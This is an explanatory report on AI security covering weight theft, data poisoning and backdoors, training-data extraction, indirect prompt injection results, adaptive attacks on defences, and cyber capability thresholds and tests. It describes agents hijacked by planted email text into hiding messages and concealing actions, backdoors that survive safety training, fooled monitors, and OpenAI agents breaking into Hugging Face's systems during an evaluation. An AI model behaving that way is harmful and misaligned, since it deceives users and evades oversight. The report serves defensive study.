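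RAND listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. Experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attacker could feasibly use the method it blocks. For example, eight methods were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company needs defences against them only at the top two levels.

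Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware can help protect a model's weights even after an intruder has got in. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 116 days, which gives the developer time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work without hampering legitimate use. The limits would do little to protect research ideas, which an engineer can memorize. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes separate security levels for such ideas.

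RAND's levels assess an organisation because a model contributes very little to its own protection. If one company kept a model file on an isolated network and another kept an identical copy on a researcher's laptop, questioning the model would not reveal which copy was easier to steal. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists five areas that need work before anyone can reach SL5: hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. A few of RAND's measures involve the model, such as training it to resist malicious inputs, but most concern the people and machines around it.

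A security level is partly a prediction about which attackers a system would stop, because staged break-ins can't reproduce everything a foreign intelligence agency might do. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for AI data centres at that level. A written standard makes it easier to check a company's claim to have reached SL5, but it doesn't show that any company has.

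RAND does not say which level a particular model needs. Developers and lawmakers decide that, and EU lawmakers have required protection for the most capable models. The levels also cover only theft, so a developer at SL4 could still train its model on data that an attacker had corrupted.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Developers gather training text from a huge number of websites, and some datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to poison such a dataset by buying some of the listed domains and replacing their pages. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, which is an attack on availability. It can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants.

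Researchers measure a backdoor by how often inputs containing the trigger produce the attacker's result, and by how well the model performs on all other inputs. For example, a coding assistant might insert a flaw in 95 of 100 programs when the request mentions a certain company, and write sound code otherwise. The backdoor works 95% of the time and doesn't reduce the model's performance in ordinary use, so a customer could try the assistant for a month without suspecting anything.

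An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger has as much difficulty finding a backdoor as the customer does. If the trigger is a string of 12 random letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities. A clean result on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Backdoors can also survive later training, including safety training.

The official advice therefore relies heavily on tracing where data and models came from. According to TechInformed, the NSA and its partners tell organisations to quarantine and test outside data, check digital signatures and keep a register of verified model versions. As with theft, much of the evidence about security has to come from the organisation's records.

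### Extraction of private data

Models memorise some of their training data, and a user can sometimes get it back by asking. To measure this, researchers plant a "canary", a made-up secret, in the training data and later check how strongly the model favours it over alternatives. The usual measure is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

For example, a researcher might plant the sentence "My PIN is 4071" in the training data, then use the trained model to rank all 10,000 possible PINs by probability. If 4071 ranks as the most probable, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(1), or about 13.3. If it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1, and the ranking would barely help an attacker guess it.

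Testers can also measure how much information they extract from a model. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed information such as email addresses more than 8% of the time, though they sometimes gave the wrong owner. In other experiments, a small fixed set of questions recovered over 60% of the hidden instructions that application builders had given to certain models. These rates vary greatly with the model and how much the attacker already knows, since more specific questions tend to extract more information.

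Unlike most attacks on AI, extraction of training data has a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and therefore how much anyone can learn about that record. Stronger guarantees generally make the model less useful. The guarantee also covers only training data, so it would not protect an email that an agent reads after training.

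### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker can take control of an agent by hiding a line in an email it reads. The attacker might make the agent forward private messages (a breach of confidentiality), write a false summary (integrity) or start an endless task (availability).

Testers measure a model's resistance to attacks with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Attackers can usually try again, so a low rate can still give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

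| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The lowest and highest rates in the table come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), for which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave a final answer that concealed it. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

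Attacks succeeded at least occasionally against all 13 models. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, over 12,000 attempts, and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 19,600. Attackers could see how a model responded and revise their text, and the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design the scenarios, and some of the authors work for companies whose models were tested, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

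The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. No attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so 100 more attempts at one of those might achieve nothing. Attackers can also reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model against the same model, at least half worked again, so a message that took hundreds of attempts to find might need only one or two on the next victim.

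#### How the scoring changes the result

The same competition gives very different figures depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack succeeded in every scenario. The per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating how often a single malicious email will work, and the per-scenario rate for judging whether a determined attacker will eventually get through.

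The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how a test defines success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other requirements, chiefly concealment, in roughly half of those. Ignoring concealment would have almost doubled its measured rate.

Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, meaning one request from the user and the agent's work on it. They did not test attacks that unfold over several turns. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them more vulnerable.

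The 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer model, so the drop is less reassuring than it looks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. The paper examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones.

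The figures from Nasr and colleagues are not comparable with the 0.5% that Dziemian and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and many rounds of revision, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. Dziemian and colleagues counted each failed attempt. Interpreting an attack success rate requires knowing how many attempts the testers made, whether they could adapt, and what they counted as one attempt.

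### Open-weight models

RAND excludes open-weight models from its security levels because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Confidentiality doesn't apply to weights that the developer has chosen to publish, so it would be misleading to say that an open-weight model either passes or fails a test for theft.

The other parts of the definition still apply, but to each copy. A hospital that runs an open-weight model needs to know that it downloaded the genuine file and that nobody has altered it since. It also has to protect the patient records the model reads. It has one advantage over a customer who rents access, which is that the developer can't withdraw a model already on the hospital's computers.

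Publishing the weights also gives attackers what Vassilev and colleagues call "model control". Attackers who change their own copies don't affect the hospital's, but they can study the model's internal calculations to design attacks on other people's copies, or on closed models that respond in similar ways.

Such attacks carry over to some models better than others. In the competition, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A tester who develops attacks only on weak models may therefore overestimate how well a strong model resists attack.

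Open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models, but attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model. Some developers and governments already assess open models by how they behave under attack. The US evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, included such tests. In December 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding weaknesses in models and measuring whether a fix works. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners were contributing evaluations for open-weight models in particular. NVIDIA itself promotes open-weight models, so buyers may still want results from another source.

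### Whether a model can be secure by itself

The same attack success rate can lead to different harm depending on what a model is allowed to do. Suppose three companies use the same model in agents that read customers' emails, and an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking each agent with a single email. The first company's agent can only write summaries, so a successful attack produces a bad summary. The second company's agent can draft payments, but an employee has to approve them and may catch a strange one before it goes out. The third company's agent can send money on its own, so a successful attack loses the company money.

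Monitoring also helps, but only if it covers the agent's actions. A successful attack in the competition usually left a normal-looking final answer, so a user who read only that answer would not have noticed the attack. The evidence was in the record of the agent's actions, which is often too long for a person to check. A company could use a second model to check it, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

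The choice of model still affects how often attacks succeed. In the competition, different models faced largely the same scenarios with the same tools, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. General ability did not explain the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each developer trains its models.

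Testers can measure a model's resistance to a stated attack, but whether anyone is secure also depends on what the model can access. Modern encryption comes with proofs that it is secure under certain conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning methods, so a low attack success rate shows only how the model did against the attackers who tried.

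One suggested defence is to design systems on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes take control of the model. A company might have one model read outside emails without access to any tools, and pass only a few fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, to a second model that does have access to tools. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but would find it much harder to give the second model new instructions. This design makes the system less flexible, because a customer's genuine request to pay in two instalments would not reach the second model either.

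## How cybersecurity risk from a model is defined

Cybersecurity risk from frontier models usually refers to the risk to other people's systems, such as hospital networks, web browsers and power companies. A developer can keep its model fully secure and still endanger those systems by selling access to the model. People often conflate what a model can do, what it adds to an attacker's abilities, and how much harm to expect.

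### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a browser and writing an exploit for it. Risk is the harm to expect over a given period. In its simplest form:

risk = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

For a particular attacker, uplift is the difference between two chances:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best tool available without it

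A new model can be much more capable than its predecessor without adding any risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals attack small clinics 1,000 times a year and each successful attack costs a clinic $200,000. The criminals use a free hacking tool that solves 70 of the 100 tasks in a test, and 5% of their attacks succeed. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year. Now suppose a developer whose last model solved 40 of the tasks releases one that solves 70. Criminals who switch to it succeed as often as before, so the uplift is zero and the expected loss is still $10 million a year.

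| What the criminals use | Tasks solved | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | $4 million |
| The free tool | 70 | 1,000 | 5% | $10 million |
| The new model, at the same cost | 70 | 1,000 | 5% | $10 million |
| The new model, at a third of the cost | 70 | 3,000 | 5% | $30 million |

How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. The new model adds $6 million a year to the clinics' losses compared with the tools of 2021, and nothing compared with the free tool. An official deciding whether to allow this release needs the comparison with the free tool. But if every developer compares its model only with what is already available, each can truthfully report no uplift while the clinics' losses more than double.

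Success rates also don't reflect the effect of price. If the new model is cheap enough, criminals might make 3,000 attempts instead of 1,000. Each attempt is no more likely to succeed, so the uplift is still zero by this definition, but the clinics lose three times as much.

Testers can measure capability in a laboratory. To measure uplift, they also need a comparison group working without the model. To estimate risk, they must guess how many criminals will attempt attacks and how well victims have prepared. That may be why some developers write their thresholds mainly in terms of capability.

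### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding which models need extra safeguards. It is concerned with what OpenAI calls severe harm, on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity:

- High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. For example, it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.
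- Critical: the model, equipped with tools, finds and exploits zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and without human intervention. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI might rate a model High if it could take over ordinary, reasonably well-run company networks by known methods. It would rate a model Critical if the model invented its own way through strong defences when told only to stop a bank's payments. The company requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

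OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures uplift, because it specifies both the attacker and the alternative to using the model. A model meets it by giving meaningful help to a "novice" with basic technical training, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The cyber thresholds specify neither an attacker nor an alternative and mostly describe absolute ability, although "removes existing bottlenecks" implies some comparison with how attackers work now.

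Uplift does affect which kinds of risk OpenAI tracks. To be tracked, a harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it with existing tools and no frontier AI, and OpenAI again suggests 2021 as the baseline. By that standard, the new model in the clinic example would be a new danger even though criminals already had an equally good tool.

A threshold for absolute ability doesn't become more lenient each time a competitor releases a stronger model. It also covers an agent that breaks into a network on its own, even though such an agent gives no attacker any uplift. The drawback is that a developer may have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. OpenAI partly allows for this. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It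 must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Test scores inform the judgement but don't determine it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still assigned review to the advisory group and oversight to the board committee. Outside experts can supply evidence, but under this framework OpenAI doesn't need their agreement.

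*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. That threshold matters because High cyber capability also requires OpenAI to guard against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, before using it widely inside the company. Recognising High capability too late would delay that protection.

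### Other definitions in use

OpenAI has described the High level in different ways. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) said High models could develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. The part about exploits is stricter than "reasonably hardened targets" and comes close to the Critical level. The part about assistance is looser, since a model can assist a team of hackers without automating their work. Some models could therefore be High under one description and not under the other.

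OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its middle tier for cybersecurity repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, but also specifies who the attackers would be, as it applies to a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The top tier is almost identical to Critical. The threshold for harm is much lower than in the Preparedness Framework, because it includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

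The same document covers "cyber offense", one of the risks that OpenAI assesses under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI describes it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious actors to start or by increasing their impact. This broad definition of uplift covers both beginners and experts. It sets no threshold for how capable the model must be, so OpenAI needs the tiers to turn it into a test.

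| Definition | Ability or uplift | Attacker assumed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Mostly ability | None specified | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability | None needed | Hardened, including many critical systems |
| OpenAI, middle legal tier | Uplift, shown by ability | Small organisations | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations |
| OpenAI's account of "cyber offense" | Uplift | Any malicious actor | Includes critical systems, no set level of protection |

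The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework also used uplift. A model reached the cyber threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is close to the formula for risk, but it requires the company to estimate how attackers would use the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cybersecurity threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. The US government's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't compare it with these.

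### How OpenAI applied its levels in 2026

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill. Earlier models had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

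OpenAI still said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It called success on the tests "necessary but not sufficient", partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI could rule out High capability if a model failed any test, but could not confirm it even if the model passed them all. It applied the safeguards anyway. In March it did the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with these protections, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

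A developer may therefore treat a model as High even when it probably isn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 new models are High and all 20 pass the tests, but so do 24 of the other 80. Fewer than half of the 44 models that pass are High. If the developer treats all 44 as High, it restricts 24 unnecessarily but misses none of the dangerous ones.

OpenAI's rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring those who want to release a model without the safeguards to show that it isn't dangerous. That is sensible if a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary restriction, although honest defenders are worse off when the model refuses to help them.

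The rule is only as reliable as the tests used to rule a model out. OpenAI's own framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what users may eventually get a model to do. A model that fails in February might pass in June with better tools, so the rule gives a failure too much weight. And if every new model passes, the tests can't rule any of them out, and "treated as High" no longer distinguishes between them.

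#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It based this on preliminary tests and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

If a model is definitely Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, some training of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) justified the strictest of these controls on the grounds that Astra "may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios'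 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI moved from doubt to a positive finding. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model found and used two zero-days during a test on V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In expert-led assessments, it also combined flaws in a hardened browser to run commands on the computer underneath. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

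These are strong results, but the published examples involve browser software and an operating system, and the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge how far the examples supported a claim about many systems. It has mixed incentives, since a Critical rating can delay a product but also makes the model look powerful.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical rating on the day of release. A Critical rating therefore does not prohibit a model's release.

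Models below the Critical level can still do damage. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. A break-in at one company can be serious even if it causes far less harm than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's levels are meant to prevent.

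### Does a better hacker make everyone less secure?

Skill at finding flaws is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. One could therefore argue that any gain in cyber capability is a loss of security.

1. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder wants to repair it or exploit it. This is largely true. OpenAI says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. But the later steps differ. A defender has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get people to install it, while an attacker has to get in and often has to stay hidden.

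2. Attackers will get the skill as well as defenders. This is likely in the long run, but defenders may get it first. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers before expanding access, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Their head start lasts only until attackers obtain a model that is just as good. In 2025, OpenAI said that it expected misuse might be possible with any developer's frontier model.

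3. Attackers can exploit flaws before defenders repair them. This is the least certain premise. OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. The model also helped to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, and 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the people who maintain the software, with suggested repairs. These figures show that a model can find flaws by the hundred. They don't show how long the repairs take, or how many users install them.

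4. Therefore, a more capable model leads to more successful attacks. This follows only if the attackers gain more than the defenders.

The clinic example shows how the conclusion can fail. Suppose defenders also use the new model to make repairs that cut the criminals' success rate from 5% to 3%. With 1,000 attempts a year, the expected loss falls from $10 million to $6 million. But if the model is also cheap enough for criminals to make 3,000 attempts, the loss rises to $18 million. The success rate would then have to fall below about 1.7% to bring the loss under the original $10 million.

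A model's capability therefore reduces security if attackers can use it before repairs reach the people at risk, but not by itself. OpenAI's thresholds don't measure who gets access first or how quickly repairs spread, so a Critical rating shows that a model could do great damage if misused, but not that the world is less secure overall. Restricting a model can also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber functions would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

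### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the US Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects things like bank transfers, private messages and medical records. The risk the agencies described involved no reported attack or misuse. They didn't identify the affected systems, but judged there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

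A separate NSA warning on the same day sounded more alarming. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the warning called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA signed both statements, and they are compatible, because a weakness can matter greatly to a few military networks without being immediate or widespread. The NSA addressed its advice to agencies that work with national security systems, some of whose secrets must be protected for decades.

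Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the discoveries are. Anthropic had published theoretical findings on cryptography earlier that week, but a US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not say which companies had made the disclosures.

Definitions based on hacking ability fit this case poorly. OpenAI's High level includes automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, but a mathematical result that weakens a code is not yet a working exploit. The Critical level requires working exploits or an attack the model can carry out. A model that is excellent at mathematics but very bad at breaking into networks might make such a discovery and still do badly on every hacking test.

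Uplift is also hard to assess. Attackers gain nothing while the discovery stays secret, but they could gain a great deal at once if someone stole it or another model found it independently. Everyone who relied on the affected cryptography would depend on the developer to keep its research notes secret. Safeguards against misuse would not necessarily help, since the companies themselves reported the discoveries.

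The formula for risk still works, but some of the attempts may already have happened. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can. Suppose a spy copied 10,000 encrypted medical records from a hospital in 2024 and couldn't read them. If a new discovery gives him a 1% chance of breaking the encryption on all of them, the expected number of exposed records rises from zero to 100 without another attack. Upgrading the hospital's encryption would protect future records but not the copies the spy already has.

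OpenAI's description of "cyber offense" fits the case best, because it includes the risk that automated discovery of vulnerabilities will enable attacks on critical systems. But it is so broad that it would cover both a minor weakness in an obscure cipher and a method for reading most of the world's bank traffic. An evaluator would still need to know which systems use the cipher, how much computing power the method requires, and how soon the systems' owners can switch to a stronger one.

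## How cyber capability is measured

Developers' thresholds describe cyber capability in general terms, such as attacking "reasonably hardened targets". To test whether a model has reached a threshold, evaluators must choose specific tasks and decide what counts as completing them. The tests range from written questions to trials in which people attack simulated systems with a model's help. Realistic tests usually cost more, so evaluators run them fewer times and get less precise results.

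| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A written question | The right answer | Any action |
| Capture the flag | A small system with a planted flaw | A hidden string of text | Long operations, real software |
| Known flaws | Real software with a flaw already on record | A crash or a working exploit | Discovering the flaw |
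| Unknown flaws | Real software in its current state | A new flaw, or an exploit for it | Moving through a network |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network | A goal such as an administrator's password | Usually defenders and real users |
| Trial with people | A human partner | More successes than people have without it | Usually expert attackers |

### Tests of single skills

The quickest method, which AISI calls a common technique, is to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. A question might show four lines of code and ask which one lets a visitor read other customers' orders. A model that answers correctly can recognise the flaw in those four lines, but it may not be able to find the same flaw in a million lines of code, or exploit it.

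In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model gets a small computer system with a planted flaw and has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called the "flag". Scoring is easy because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. Cybench, a well-known public set, takes its 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. AISI has its own set, and no model could complete the expert-level tasks in it before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

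A model attempting a CTF is also told that there is something to find, so it may keep searching when it would give up on a real system that might have no flaw.

Many tests of single skills are now close to saturation, the point where the best models score so highly that a test can't tell them apart. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gives this as a reason for building longer tests.

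Other tests use known flaws in real software. CyberGym gives the model a description of a flaw and the unpatched source code, and the model has to write an input that triggers the flaw in the unpatched program but not in the patched one. CVE-Bench gives the model a copy of a web application with a serious flaw from the public catalogue and asks it to carry out an attack, such as changing the database. Real code is much messier than a puzzle, but the model's training data may have included information about the flaw.

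A model's measured cyber capability can depend heavily on which stage of an attack counts as success. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of Chrome, and gives credit for each stage from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. The leading US models averaged 76% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap is wider if only the last stage counts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading US models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

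Some tests have a model search for software flaws that nobody has found yet. In one such test by OpenAI, Astra found two zero-days in V8. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a similar test on an operating system, Astra wrote a working exploit within 12 hours. These tests are the most convincing demonstrations of a single skill, but they're hard to score. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so evaluators can't report a percentage, and a model that finds nothing may have been searching code with no flaws. AI developers also tend to withhold the details until the software's makers have fixed the flaws, so outsiders can't check the claim quickly.

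Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids part of the scoring problem by using a fixed list of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The test is far from saturated. Socket adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

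### Cyber ranges and "The Last Ones"

A real intrusion involves many steps, and a model can be good at each of them and still fail. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but can't put them in order or recover from their own errors. Small differences in reliability, which a test of single skills would barely show, also compound over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with 96% probability, independently of the others, it will finish the attack 27% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish 52% of the time.

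Evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to explore it, gain control of one machine after another and finally take over the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model normally gets up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text usually a bit shorter than a word) per attempt.

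In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the equipment.

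By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 finished once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the highest result, 8 of 10. That figure comes from AISI's findings in the model's system card, as quoted in Onyx Digital's personal blog post *It was in the system card*.

| Model | Reported | Attempts finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
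| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |

#### What ten attempts can show

The last column of the table gives the Wilson interval, a standard way of calculating which success rates are compatible with a small number of attempts. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the limits are:

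(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + z²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 31% and 60%, so the newer version may be no better at this range. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes would occur about 37% of the time. But only the newer version has finished Cooling Tower, which is some evidence that it improved.

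Larger gaps and more attempts both make a comparison more informative. If two models were equally good, a result as lopsided as 1 of 10 attempts against 7 of 10 would occur only about 2% of the time. If the two versions had finished 15 and 30 of 50 attempts, the intervals would be 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, which don't overlap.

The intervals cover only how much results vary by chance when the same test is repeated. All the attempts took place on one network, so even 1,000 attempts would not show how well a model does on a different network.

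### A harder range

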